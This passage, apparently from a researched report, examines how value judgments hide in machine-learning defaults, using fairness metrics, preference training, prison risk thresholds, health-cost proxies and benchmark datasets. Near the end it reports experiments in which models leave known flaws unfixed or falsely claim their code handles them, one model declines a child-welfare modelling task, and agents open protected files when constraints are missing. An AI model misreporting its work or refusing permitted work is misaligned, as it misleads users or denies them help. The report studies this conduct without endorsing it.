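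Equality between groups also does not determine how many people to flag. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a wrongful flag. By the threshold formula, a court should flag everyone with a risk above 28% if the ratio is 2.6, and everyone above about 6% if it is 15. In the Broward data, even defendants with the lowest score reoffended 22% of the time, so a court using the ratio of 15 would flag every defendant.

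Few people would insist on exact equality, and approximate equality is easier to achieve. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, showed that slightly relaxing the demands lets a large set of models meet several of them at once. How much relaxation is needed depends on the data. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower bound for calibrated scores. The two groups' average scores can differ among people who reoffend and among people who do not, and a weighted average of these two gaps must be at least the difference in base rates times the average error of the scores. If the base rates differ by 0.2 and the scores are off by 0.4 on average, the bound is 0.08. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that designers and regulators should therefore ask how much unfairness of each type a system causes. An agent could answer that with a small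 table of error rates, but somebody still has to decide how large a gap is tolerable.

The proofs also assume that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal precision and equal error rates are compatible when people adjust their behaviour in response to the rule. Chouldechova's formula implies that an imperfect program can achieve both only if the groups end up with the same base rate.

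The recorded base rates may also be wrong. COMPAS predicts arrests, a proxy for crimes, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may produce more arrests for the same conduct. Many offenders never enter the records. In the FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites, police had solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Comparing precision with error rates cannot reveal this problem, because both are calculated from the same arrest records.

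### How pooled preferences become one ranking

Preference training has a similar choice built into its mathematics. In the usual version, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

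e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)),

where *u* is the score. The loss is large when the reward model assigns a low probability to the choice that a rater actually made.

The reward model gives each answer a single score even when raters disagree about it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each option's share of the votes against every rival. With plenty of data, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted shares add up to the same total as its actual shares, so an answer with a higher total gets a higher score.

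Suppose 60% of raters rank answer A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column.

| | A | B | C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although a majority prefers A to each rival. With the scores that minimise the loss, the reward model would predict that about 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

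B is a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second while 40% of raters put A last. But a developer who believes in majority rule would want A. The problem is that a developer who uses the standard loss can choose between these two rules without knowing it.

Details that look unrelated to anyone's values can also change the winner. If the developer leaves C out, A beats B by 60% to 40%, even though no rater ranks C first. If raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the same loss ranks A first. Raters can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, the Borda scores become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this kind of incentive.

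Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about it takes one unit of benefit from each of the 80% with high incomes and gives each of the others ten. The average gain is 1.2 units, but four out of five comparisons favour answers that omit the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Average benefit isn't a neutral standard either, since it lets a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. When disagreement among raters behaves like random noise that is similar for every answer, the standard loss ranks answers by average benefit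 anyway, so the choice of standard doesn't matter.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on real data, in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for one trained on both. Pooling the comparisons determined how much helpfulness counted against harmlessness, without anyone having to state it. The experiment did not test what a chatbot trained with these reward models would say.

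### Error costs in the loss or in the threshold

Someone who knows how bad each error is can weight the errors accordingly in the training loss or, as Elkan preferred, apply the weights to the trained model's probabilities. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) give further evidence for his advice in *Misaligned by Design*.

In their main test, which used chest X-rays, they assumed that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They trained some models with a loss that gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of other classes. They trained others with the ordinary unweighted loss and then adjusted the predicted probabilities to reflect the same ratio. With two classes, this adjustment is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01, the value the threshold formula gives for a ratio of 99 to 1.

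The models with the later adjustment did better even on the weighted loss, which the other models were trained to minimise. For pneumonia, their weighted loss was 7% lower on average over five runs, and their classifications were about 6% better when judged by the 99-to-1 costs. The later adjustment also gave a lower average loss in the other six comparisons, which covered other X-ray findings and everyday images. However, the practical benefit was often small, and for two of the X-ray findings the classifications were no better on average.

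Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing what a model learns from the decisions based on its output. With two classes and 99-to-1 weights, the output that minimizes the loss is about 98% for a patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia and 99.6% for a patient with a 70% chance, so the loss barely rewards telling these patients apart. At very low or very high probabilities, the weights can strengthen the incentive to learn, so the theory does not imply that weighting always hurts. An earlier study of two-class problems by Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded that including the costs of errors matters more than whether they are applied in training or in the decision.

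An agent may thus be right to train with the default loss, as long as it applies the user's costs afterwards. When Autor and colleagues skipped this step, the models trained with weights did significantly better than the unweighted models on the weighted measures. A later adjustment is also easier to inspect, since a user who disagrees with 99 to 1 can change one number without retraining the model.

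## Case reports of contested defaults in machine learning

People can correct a threshold that sits outside the model only if they know what it is. In 2020 the American prison system changed one without telling the public, and one prisoner found out when staff did not call his name for release. His is the first of six cases, all from before language models did much technical work, in which people made a value-laden choice in a form that looked technical.

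### Who counts as "minimum risk"

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the federal prison system to classify each prisoner's risk of reoffending as minimum, low, medium or high. To do this, the Justice Department built PATTERN, a tool that adds up points for factors such as age, history of violence and prison courses completed. One score predicts any rearrest or return to federal custody, and another predicts rearrest for a suspected act of violence. The Act leaves the department to decide which scores fall into each category.

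In March 2020, with the coronavirus spreading in crowded prisons, Attorney General William Barr ordered the prison system to move some elderly or sick prisoners to home confinement. The Marshall Project's *How Bill Barr's COVID-19 Prisoner Release Plan Could Favor White People* (2020) reported that he gave priority only to those in PATTERN's lowest risk category. According to a chart the department published in July 2019, a man belonged in that category if his violence score was 21 or less. ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* describes an unpublished draft policy, later obtained by reporters, that put the limit at 6. Blayne Davis, who was serving a sentence for fraud in Louisiana, had scored 7, which was within the published limit but above the draft one.

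The two limits may not be on the same scale, because in January 2020 the department dropped some of the tool's inputs, including age at first arrest, which may have changed prisoners' points. But a Bureau of Prisons spokesman confirmed to ProPublica that the bureau had revised the categories without informing the public, and said the 2019 chart was interim. By 21 May, about 1.8% of the people under the bureau's supervision had moved to home confinement. Roughly 20% counted as minimum risk under the 2019 chart, though not all of them would have qualified for release.

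A limit like this looks technical partly because the department described the tool's quality mainly by its AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank people, so for a given set of scores it is the same whether "minimum" ends at 21 or at 6.

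In *The Misuse of AUC*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) argue that agencies cite AUC to defend a tool while its thresholds, which are policy choices, go unnoticed. In one of their examples, a model with an AUC of 0.84 classifies six out of ten people correctly, while a model with an AUC of 0.64 classifies eight correctly. The department had called PATTERN "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were about 15% higher than their average. A reply, *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics: AUC Is Not the Problem* (2024), disputes some of the technical points. The point about thresholds does not depend on those, since it follows from the definition of AUC. The department has since acknowledged that AUC does not show how accurate the "high risk" label is.

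Figures in the Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) allow a rough estimate of the value judgment implied by the limit. Among men whom the tool placed in the "low" category for violence, one above "minimum", 9.2% were rearrested for violence. By the threshold formula, holding back a group with that risk makes sense if releasing a man who turns violent is about ten times as bad as keeping a man in prison who would not have. The estimate is crude because the rate comes from a later version of the tool and covers three years after release, not a few months of home confinement. Still, an outbreak makes it worse to keep a harmless person in prison, which in the formula raises the risk level at which anyone should be held back, whereas the reported change lowered it.

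Gerchick, Buskey and colleagues, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, call the change a policy choice about the cost to society of releasing people compared with the cost of incarceration. Officials picked the new limit deliberately and kept quiet about it, so strictly speaking it was not a silent default. But prisoners were in much the same position as a user who doesn't know that an agent has set a threshold, and the people harmed were those just above the limit.

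In 2022 the department raised other limits, those for general reoffending, and explained that it wanted more prisoners to count as minimum or low risk. Prisoners in those categories can earn more credit towards early release and use it. The table gives the department's projections for men.

| | Minimum or low risk, old limits | Minimum or low risk, new limits |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 44.0% | 55.2% |
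| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |
| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% |

The department gave three goals: wider access to the credits, smaller racial disparities and public safety. It did not change the limits for violence, which override the general ones. The new limits did not improve the predictions, and the department said they would not correct racial differences in how the scores predict. But anyone who disagreed with the new limits could see them and the rearrest rates on either side, and could argue for different ones.

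In *Formal Statement of the American Civil Liberties Union*, Gerchick and Buskey (2022) asked the department to widen the lower categories further. They also noted that men under 26 seemed unable to reach "minimum" on both scales, however many prison courses they completed. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) found that the general tool still overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people.

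The category names are a separate value judgment. In the 2022 figures, 36% of the men in the "high" category for violence were rearrested for violence, so the label was wrong about most of them if "high risk" means violence is likely. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, asks whether a 35% risk should count as high, and whether violent crimes need a lower threshold than other crimes.

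### Predicting cost in place of illness

PATTERN's thresholds determined where its scores were divided. In the best-known case about a proxy label, the dispute was over what the score measured, and changing the threshold could not have fixed that.

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra attention. Zhang and Coston cite one such program, which predicted spending instead of medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, found the program's bias by comparing signs of uncontrolled illness in Black and White patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

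Cost has technical advantages as a label. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that it summarises a patient's needs very efficiently, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. The program also did what its designers wanted, predicting costs accurately for Black and White patients alike, according to slides about the study in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. An auditor who compared its accuracy by race, using the label it was trained on, would have found nothing wrong. But costs were a biased measure of health because White patients had better access to care, and sick people who cannot get to a doctor have low healthcare costs.

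Whether the designers made an error or a value judgment depends on the purpose of the programmes. If the aim is to help the sickest patients, cost is the wrong label, and medical records can show this. But the programmes also exist to save money by preventing emergencies, and a manager who cared mainly about savings could defend that label. Even that manager should probably predict the costs that extra care could avoid rather than total costs. The 46.5% figure also depends on a value judgment, that patients with the same score should be equally ill.

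The choice harmed Black patients who were sick enough for extra help and did not get it. They could hardly have discovered the reason themselves, because that required the scores and medical records of many patients. Obermeyer and his colleagues later worked with the software's manufacturer and reported that a label combining health with cost reduced the bias by 84%. So there was a practical alternative to the convenient label, and the designers could have found it earlier by asking what the care programmes were for.

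### A hiring rule in fairness software

The most widespread default in software for detecting unfairness comes from American employment guidance. Federal agencies will generally look for discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, an employer that hires half of the men who apply would attract attention if it hired fewer than 40% of the women. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how computer scientists turned this rule of thumb into a general test of fairness.

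Disparate impact is the American legal term for a practice that harms a protected group disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended it. In a lawsuit, the two sides may argue over which population to use for comparison, statisticians test whether the gap could be due to chance, and the employer can reply that the practice is necessary for the business. Courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, which Watkins and colleagues describe as a tool for regulators with limited resources.

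An employer that hires five of ten men and three of ten women fails the four-fifths test because the women's hiring rate is only 0.6 times the men's, though the gap could easily be luck. An employer that hires 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.82, even though luck could not plausibly explain that gap.

In 2015 a group of computer scientists published a metric named "disparate impact", which applies the 80% threshold to any yes-or-no decision about any two groups. Unlike the guidance, it compares a minority with the majority instead of with the most successful group. The result also depends on which outcome the programmer counts as positive. Suppose a bank approves 95% of applicants from one group and 80% from another. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.84, which passes. But the bank refuses 5% of the first group and 20% of the second, so applicants in the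 second group are four times as likely to be refused.

Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested the 80% threshold. The four open-source ones had at least 600,000 downloads in total. One toolkit, Aequitas, extended the threshold to other measures, such as the false positive rate, and reported a "pass" for any group between 80% and 125% of the reference group's value. The designers of Microsoft's Fairlearn had deliberately suggested no threshold, but at least one data scientist using it looked for one, found 80% in IBM's toolkit and applied that.

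The 80% figure looks technical because it is a number with legal origins, but it contains a judgment about how much inequality is tolerable. Regulators made that judgment for hiring, and nobody made it for mortgages or medical care. Watkins and colleagues found the problem by reading the toolkits' documentation, and they don't identify anyone who was harmed. The most obvious risk is to organisations that mistake a pass for legal clearance. People whom a passing model treats badly would also lose out, since a pass discourages further questions. In April 2025 an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed US agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but a policy change like this does not alter the threshold already copied into software.

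### Two datasets that outlived their purpose

Research on algorithmic fairness has relied heavily on one dataset, Adult, which contains 48,842 records from a 1994 census survey. Each record describes a person, with details such as age, sex, race, education and work. The accompanying task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated the dataset to a public repository in 1996. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 algorithmic fairness papers that had used it.

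The choice of $50,000 as an income threshold affects how accurate a model is for different groups, although such a round number hardly looks like a choice. The median American income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A program that guessed "below $50,000" for every woman would therefore be right about 89% of the time. Ding and colleagues found that an ordinary model was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that this one favoured them, even though much of that accuracy comes from where the threshold was set.

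The published Adult dataset records only whether a person's income was above $50,000, so testing a different cut-off required the original incomes. Ding and colleagues recovered them by matching Adult's columns one at a time to the census files until they had rebuilt a slightly larger version of the dataset. They then trained models with cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000 and found that accuracy and unfairness both changed substantially with the cut-off.

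They also tested three standard methods for making a model fairer. One goal was demographic parity, which means predicting a high income for the same share of each group. Another was equal opportunity, which means correctly identifying the same share of each group's high earners. Reaching either goal reduced accuracy considerably more with a cut-off near $25,000 than near $50,000. With one method for achieving demographic parity, the gap in equal opportunity also grew steadily as the cut-off moved. A researcher who used only the standard dataset would have underestimated how much fairness reduces accuracy in predicting who earns an ordinary wage.

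This evidence is stronger than the usual case report because Ding and colleagues changed the default and measured the effect. It doesn't show much about harm to particular people, since a benchmark isn't used to decide things like who gets a loan. The immediate harm was to researchers, who drew general conclusions from an unusual threshold. Groups for whom those conclusions are wrong could be harmed later if a company uses the conclusions to choose a method.

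Ding and colleagues released new datasets based on more recent surveys. Their main income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult directly, but they also offer others. Using these datasets, *FETA* (2022) moved the threshold to $30,000 because the earlier experiments had found the worst unfairness there, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) dropped the threshold and predicted income itself. Neither choice is neutral. Setting the threshold where unfairness is worst makes the test demanding but unrepresentative of incomes in general.

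The Boston housing dataset has an assumption about race built into one of its columns. The economists David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld assembled the data for a 1978 paper, *Hedonic Housing Prices and the Demand for Clean Air*, which estimated what people would pay for less pollution. The column, B, equals 1000 × (*k* − 0.63)², where *k* is the share of Black residents. B falls as the share rises to 63%, then increases again. Harrison and Rubinfeld expected house prices to follow a similar curve. They thought prices would fall at first as the share rose, because White buyers would avoid Black neighbours, but would be pushed up by discrimination in areas where Black families had few other places to buy.

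Their paper included B because pollution and segregation can affect the same neighbourhoods, and without a variable for race, differences that had another cause might have been attributed to clean air. That reason no longer applied when the data became a standard exercise in predicting house prices. Scikit-learn included the dataset as a built-in example, and anyone could load it with one line of code and train a model on every column without learning what B meant. Users also could not always work backwards from B to the share of Black residents, since a value of 136.9 fits both a place where 26% of residents are Black and one where all of them are.

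M. Carlisle drew attention to the race-based variable in the Boston housing dataset in a 2019 essay, *Racist Data Destruction?* Scikit-learn's developers began warning users about the dataset in 2021 and removed it in 2022, recommending housing data from California and from Ames, Iowa, instead. The harm is hard to trace to specific people, but it mostly fell on learners, who practised feeding a model whatever columns a table contained.

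### Whose writing counts as good

Developers of language models have to filter the web pages they train on, since much of the web is spam. OpenAI filtered pages for GPT-3, its 2020 model, with a classifier that scored them by how closely they resembled sources the company considered good, including Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI called this resemblance "quality", which sounds like a property of the text.

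Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores did not match other reasonable ideas of quality, such as factual reliability or literary acclaim. The filter had turned a judgment about whose writing is worth learning from into a number, and a developer using it would discard more of what students elsewhere wrote. Scoring articles does not show whether the resulting models also serve those students worse.

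Developers still use classifiers to filter training data for quality, but they have changed how they define it. FineWeb-Edu, a large public training dataset from 2024, keeps web pages that score at least 3 out of 5 for educational value. Its classifier was trained on a language model's ratings, so those ratings partly determine which pages are kept. Educational value is easier to defend as a criterion than resemblance to pages popular on Reddit, and the developers published the threshold, but the filter still favours textbook prose over other kinds of writing.

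### How a choice becomes standard

These defaults mostly arose without anyone hiding anything. Cost was already in the records, and the 80% threshold was already in another toolkit. The dataset meant to replace Adult kept the $50,000 threshold because researchers need to compare new results with old ones. That need gives each researcher a good reason to keep a poor threshold, so it stays in use for decades.

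Publishing norms probably help value-laden choices pass as neutral technical defaults. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analysed 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Authors most often justified their work by qualities such as performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton, 2021) similarly studied 114 publications that introduced computer vision datasets, and found that their authors valued efficiency over care and universality over attention to context.

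Both studies measured what authors wrote, and researchers may consider harms that they leave out of their papers. For defaults, though, the written record matters most. A student who learns a metric from a famous paper will rarely find an explanation there of who it favours, because authors were not expected to give one.

These six cases do not show how often defaults go wrong, since reporters and researchers wrote about them because something looked amiss. Worse cases may also have gone unreported. Exposing the prison limit took a leaked draft, and exposing the health-care program took patients' medical records, neither of which most outsiders have.

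### From human conventions to models

People made all of these choices, so the cases are not evidence about what language models do. Models probably pick up the same conventions, though, because they learn from public code and papers, where the conventions are common. A model trained on a thousand tutorials that split incomes at $50,000 will probably tend to do the same. The coding agents in *Precedent or Intent?* shared a default even though the codebase contained no example to copy, which fits this explanation. But to establish where a default came from, researchers would need to train otherwise similar models with and without the convention in their data.

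An agent can also inherit a convention from its tools. If it runs a fairness toolkit and reports a "pass", it is applying the 80% threshold from American hiring law, even if it learned nothing about that law in training.

Models have probably seen the warnings about the Boston data, as they have with the threshold of 0.5. A model may be able to explain exactly what is wrong with the data when asked, and still load it when someone requests a quick example of regression. The old line of code for loading it now produces an error in scikit-learn, but an agent that uses $50,000 or 80% out of habit will get no error message.

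## Controlled tests of the choices models make when the request leaves them open

Researchers can test directly whether models fall back on such habits. They write a request that leaves something open, send it to a model many times and record its responses. Then they change a sentence of the request and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Tests are much easier to score when there is a right answer, so most of them concern statistical errors or missing facts, and only a few come close to a question of value.

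### Predicting what happened or what would have happened

Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September. Every request described a dataset, showed ten sample rows and asked for Python code to predict one of the columns. That column recorded whether a child was reported again within six months in the child-welfare hotline requests, a patient's healthcare costs in the health requests, and a jobseeker's later earnings in the employment requests. In each case, an agency would use the predictions to decide whom to help. Each model received seven wordings of the request for each of four datasets (two of them for child welfare), with 30 repeats of each combination, for a total of 9,240 responses.

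The agencies' past decisions affected the outcomes in their records. Suppose that 60% of the children in one group would be reported again if the agency did nothing and 15% if it stepped in, and that it stepped in for nine out of ten. The recorded rate will be 19.5%. In a second group, 30% would be reported again without help and 10% with it, and the agency stepped in for one in ten. The recorded rate will be 28%. A program that learns from these records without accounting for whether the agency stepped in will rank the second group as riskier, and an agency that relies on it may stop helping the children who benefited most.

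Such a program estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average recorded outcome *Y* among people with features *X*. The agency needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], where *Y*(0) is the outcome a person would have without intervention. The simplest way to estimate it is to train only on people for whom the agency did not intervene. This works if those people are comparable to people with the same recorded features who did get help, and if every combination of features that matters includes some people who got no help. The first assumption can easily fail, because a hotline worker may act on something alarming in a call that the data doesn't include.

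The table shows how often the code estimated the intended quantity, first with no hint and then with a plain description of the setting.

| | Child welfare | Health | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, no hint | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Newer models, no hint | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Older models, setting described | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models, setting described | 100% | 99% | 99% |

When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, both sets of models succeeded at least 99% of the time.

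The newer models can apply the relevant statistics and do so when the request points toward them. But the description was a fairly strong hint. In the child-welfare version, the model was told that outcomes might differ depending on whether the agency opened an investigation, that an investigation might protect children, and that the column recording that decision could be used during training. The request without a hint asked for a model of the recorded column. A model that simply predicted that column satisfied the literal request, although the list of columns explained that investigated families had received services and the request mentioned future screening decisions.

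The models probably did best on employment because its dataset is famous in the literature on cause and effect, which Zhang and Coston suspect the models saw in training. If so, a model's default choices depend partly on whether textbooks discuss the problem alongside that kind of data, and models may not do as well on unfamiliar datasets.

### Silence in the code and silence in the explanation

A model can use a default in its code and still tell the user about it. Zhang and Coston scored the code and its explanation separately. When the newer models had no hint, their responses fell into four outcomes. Each column totals 150 responses.

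| | Child welfare | Health | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code estimates the intended quantity | 34 | 3 | 117 |
| Code does not, and the explanation states this outright | 63 | 25 | 21 |
| Code does not, and the explanation mentions the problem less directly | 23 | 35 | 0 |
| Code does not, and the explanation omits the problem | 30 | 87 | 12 |

In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the model mentioned the problem but left it in the code. GPT-6 Astra mentioned it in 28 of its 30 responses and fixed it in none, while Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in all 30 and fixed it in 24.

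One employment response warned that its model did not estimate earnings without training and left the problem unfixed. A user who reads the warning can ask for a different model. But code tends to be shared without its explanation, and a colleague who receives only the program gets a risk score with no note of what it leaves out. The 87 health responses in the last row are worse, because their explanations would not have warned even a careful reader.

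The first row of the table is the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses, and in the main check, which covered 105 responses from newer models, it disagreed with a human author about the code in one case and about whether the explanation mentioned the problem in ten. Zhang and Coston did not run the code or show the responses to analysts, so the experiment does not measure how many users would have noticed the problem.

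Some explanations were also wrong. In one child-welfare response, the model trained on all the records, then told the user that its output ranked cases by their risk if the agency did not step in. Older models made similar misleading claims in 3.8% of responses when the request gave no hint and in 8.1% when it described the setting. For newer models, the rates were 1.1% and 0.15%, respectively. Describing the problem evidently led some older models to claim a solution they had not written.

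The results for assumptions are less encouraging. One wording of the request told the model to train only on people who had received no intervention and briefly explained why. Nearly all the models complied, but the older ones named an assumption behind the method in only 2.4% of the responses that followed it, and the newer ones in 21.1%. In child welfare, when the newer models got only the plain description and chose the method themselves, they named an assumption in 133 of the 139 responses that Zhang and Coston scored for this. When the request dictated the method, they did so in 54 of 150, and Opus 5.5 accounted for 29 of those 54. Models may leave out assumptions because an instruction suggests that the user has already considered them. Often the user hasn't, and someone who copies a method from a colleague probably most needs to know what it assumes.

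In a follow-up, Zhang and Coston asked the older models how confident they were that their choice of child-welfare records avoided the distortion caused by services. The models could also answer that their approach did not attempt this, and they did so for 306 of the 410 programs that estimated the wrong quantity. The models could therefore often recognize the problem when asked. But the question itself described the problem, so a user would already have to understand it to ask.

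All of this concerns validity, or whether a program estimates what its user needs. The experiment held the value-laden choices fixed, since the requests specified which column to predict, even when that column was healthcare cost, the biased proxy label discussed earlier.

Two side results do bear on values. Zhang and Coston read 120 responses from four of the older models to see whether the models recognised the health data from its published source, and found ten that linked costs to unequal access to care. Six were from Claude Opus 4.8 and four from GPT-5.6 Sol. A later search found the names of source datasets, studies or authors in 26.3% of the newer models' health responses. Some of those responses may have warned about the proxy label, but the search did not check what they said about the sources.

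With no hint, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to build the child-welfare model in 21 of 60 responses across the two child-welfare datasets. It cited concerns about ranking individual children and families, and offered code for overall statistics instead. This is the clearest instance in the experiment of a model treating a technical request as a question of value. None of the newer models declined.

### Which facts about a person a program uses

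Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, tested a value-laden choice more directly by letting models decide which facts about people a program may use. They asked ten models for programs that predict outcomes such as creditworthiness, reoffending and insurance charges, and let them use any attributes from a list. Each list mixed ordinary attributes, such as savings or prior convictions, with sensitive ones, such as race, sex and age. It also included a person's ID number, favourite colour and favourite prime number, to test whether the models would drop irrelevant attributes. Some requests were for if-statements, which are explicit rules such as "if savings are below this amount, refuse". Others were for a machine learning pipeline, which is code that trains a model on data.

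On average, a sensitive attribute appeared in about 88% of the pipelines and about 59% of the if-statement programs. The paper's abstract gives 87.7% and 59.2%, its main results give 88.3% and 58.7%, and one passage puts the pipelines at 83.3%. Sensitive attributes appeared more often in the pipelines by any of these figures. Some of the variation probably comes from leaving one model out, since the paper refers in some places to nine models and in others to ten. With 20 sensitive attributes, that would also explain why it reports both 180 and 200 combinations of model, dataset and attribute.

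The models mostly dropped the irrelevant attributes. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept sensitive attributes 89.1% of the time and irrelevant ones 11.0% of the time. Bui and colleagues conclude that the models included the sensitive attributes deliberately. The evidence fits a weaker reading just as well, that the models keep anything that might improve accuracy. Age might help to predict a loan default, but someone's favourite colour won't. On this reading, the models maximise accuracy by default and include race because the request doesn't tell them to leave it out.

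The models used sensitive attributes more often in pipelines than in if-statements. An if-statement that uses race has to specify which race gets the worse score, which looks blatantly discriminatory, whereas a pipeline lists race as one more column and training determines its effect. The same decision may be easier to make in a more technical form. Part of the gap arises because an if-statement program has room for only so many conditions. As the number of ordinary attributes on one list rose from 5 to 90, Llama's use of sensitive attributes fell from 90% to 20% in if-statements but only from 95% to 93% in pipelines. However, even when the models had to write only the step that selects the data for a pipeline, they used sensitive attributes 16% more often than in if-statements.

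The models could recognize sensitive attributes in the code they had written. When Bui and colleagues showed them finished code and asked whether it used such attributes, their accuracy differed by less than 1.2 percentage points between the two kinds of program. A general instruction to avoid biased code did little to narrow the gap. The most effective instruction, which told the models to leave out sensitive attributes and think step by step, narrowed it but did not close it.

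The study counts every use of a sensitive attribute as bias. Under this standard, known as fairness through unawareness, a program is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected characteristics. The standard has obvious appeal in lending or hiring, where discrimination law applies. But a program that leaves out race can still use a postcode that closely tracks it, as Bui and colleagues acknowledge. Leaving out an attribute can also be unfair. If women reoffend less often than men with the same record, a program that ignores sex will overstate the risk that women pose. The study also treats age and region as sensitive when predicting insurance charges, though many people would think age is plainly relevant there.

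Including race and excluding it are therefore both value-laden choices, and an agent that did either should tell its user. In a sample that Bui and colleagues checked by hand, every program used the sensitive attributes as ordinary inputs, with no step to correct for unfairness. They scored only the code and do not report whether the models commented on this in the surrounding text, so the experiment establishes a default but not whether the models disclosed it. The models were also mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, ranging from CodeGemma 7B to Qwen2.5 72B, with GPT-5 Mini the only commercial one. Newer models improved so much in Zhang and Coston's experiment that current models may well behave differently here too.

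### Missing permissions and unclear targets

Other experiments remove information that an agent needs to act. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 office and programming tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or repairing a network connection. Each task had one complete request and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints (rules about what the agent may open or change) were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

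| Request | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Asked a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

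Unclear and missing constraints lowered completion by 2.1 percentage points and compliance by 73.0 points, averaged across the two cases. An employer who checked only whether the work got done would hardly notice a difference.

The drop of 73 points overstates the agents' misconduct, because Huang and colleagues held them to rules they hadn't been told. In the meeting task, the full request forbids the agent to open certain protected files. The version with missing constraints omits this ban and tells the agent to use any "readiness or validation material" that seems useful. The protected files appear to be such material, so an agent that opens them is following instructions. Even the ambiguous version, which forbids only material that is clearly secret, describes one of these files as necessary for completing the submission.

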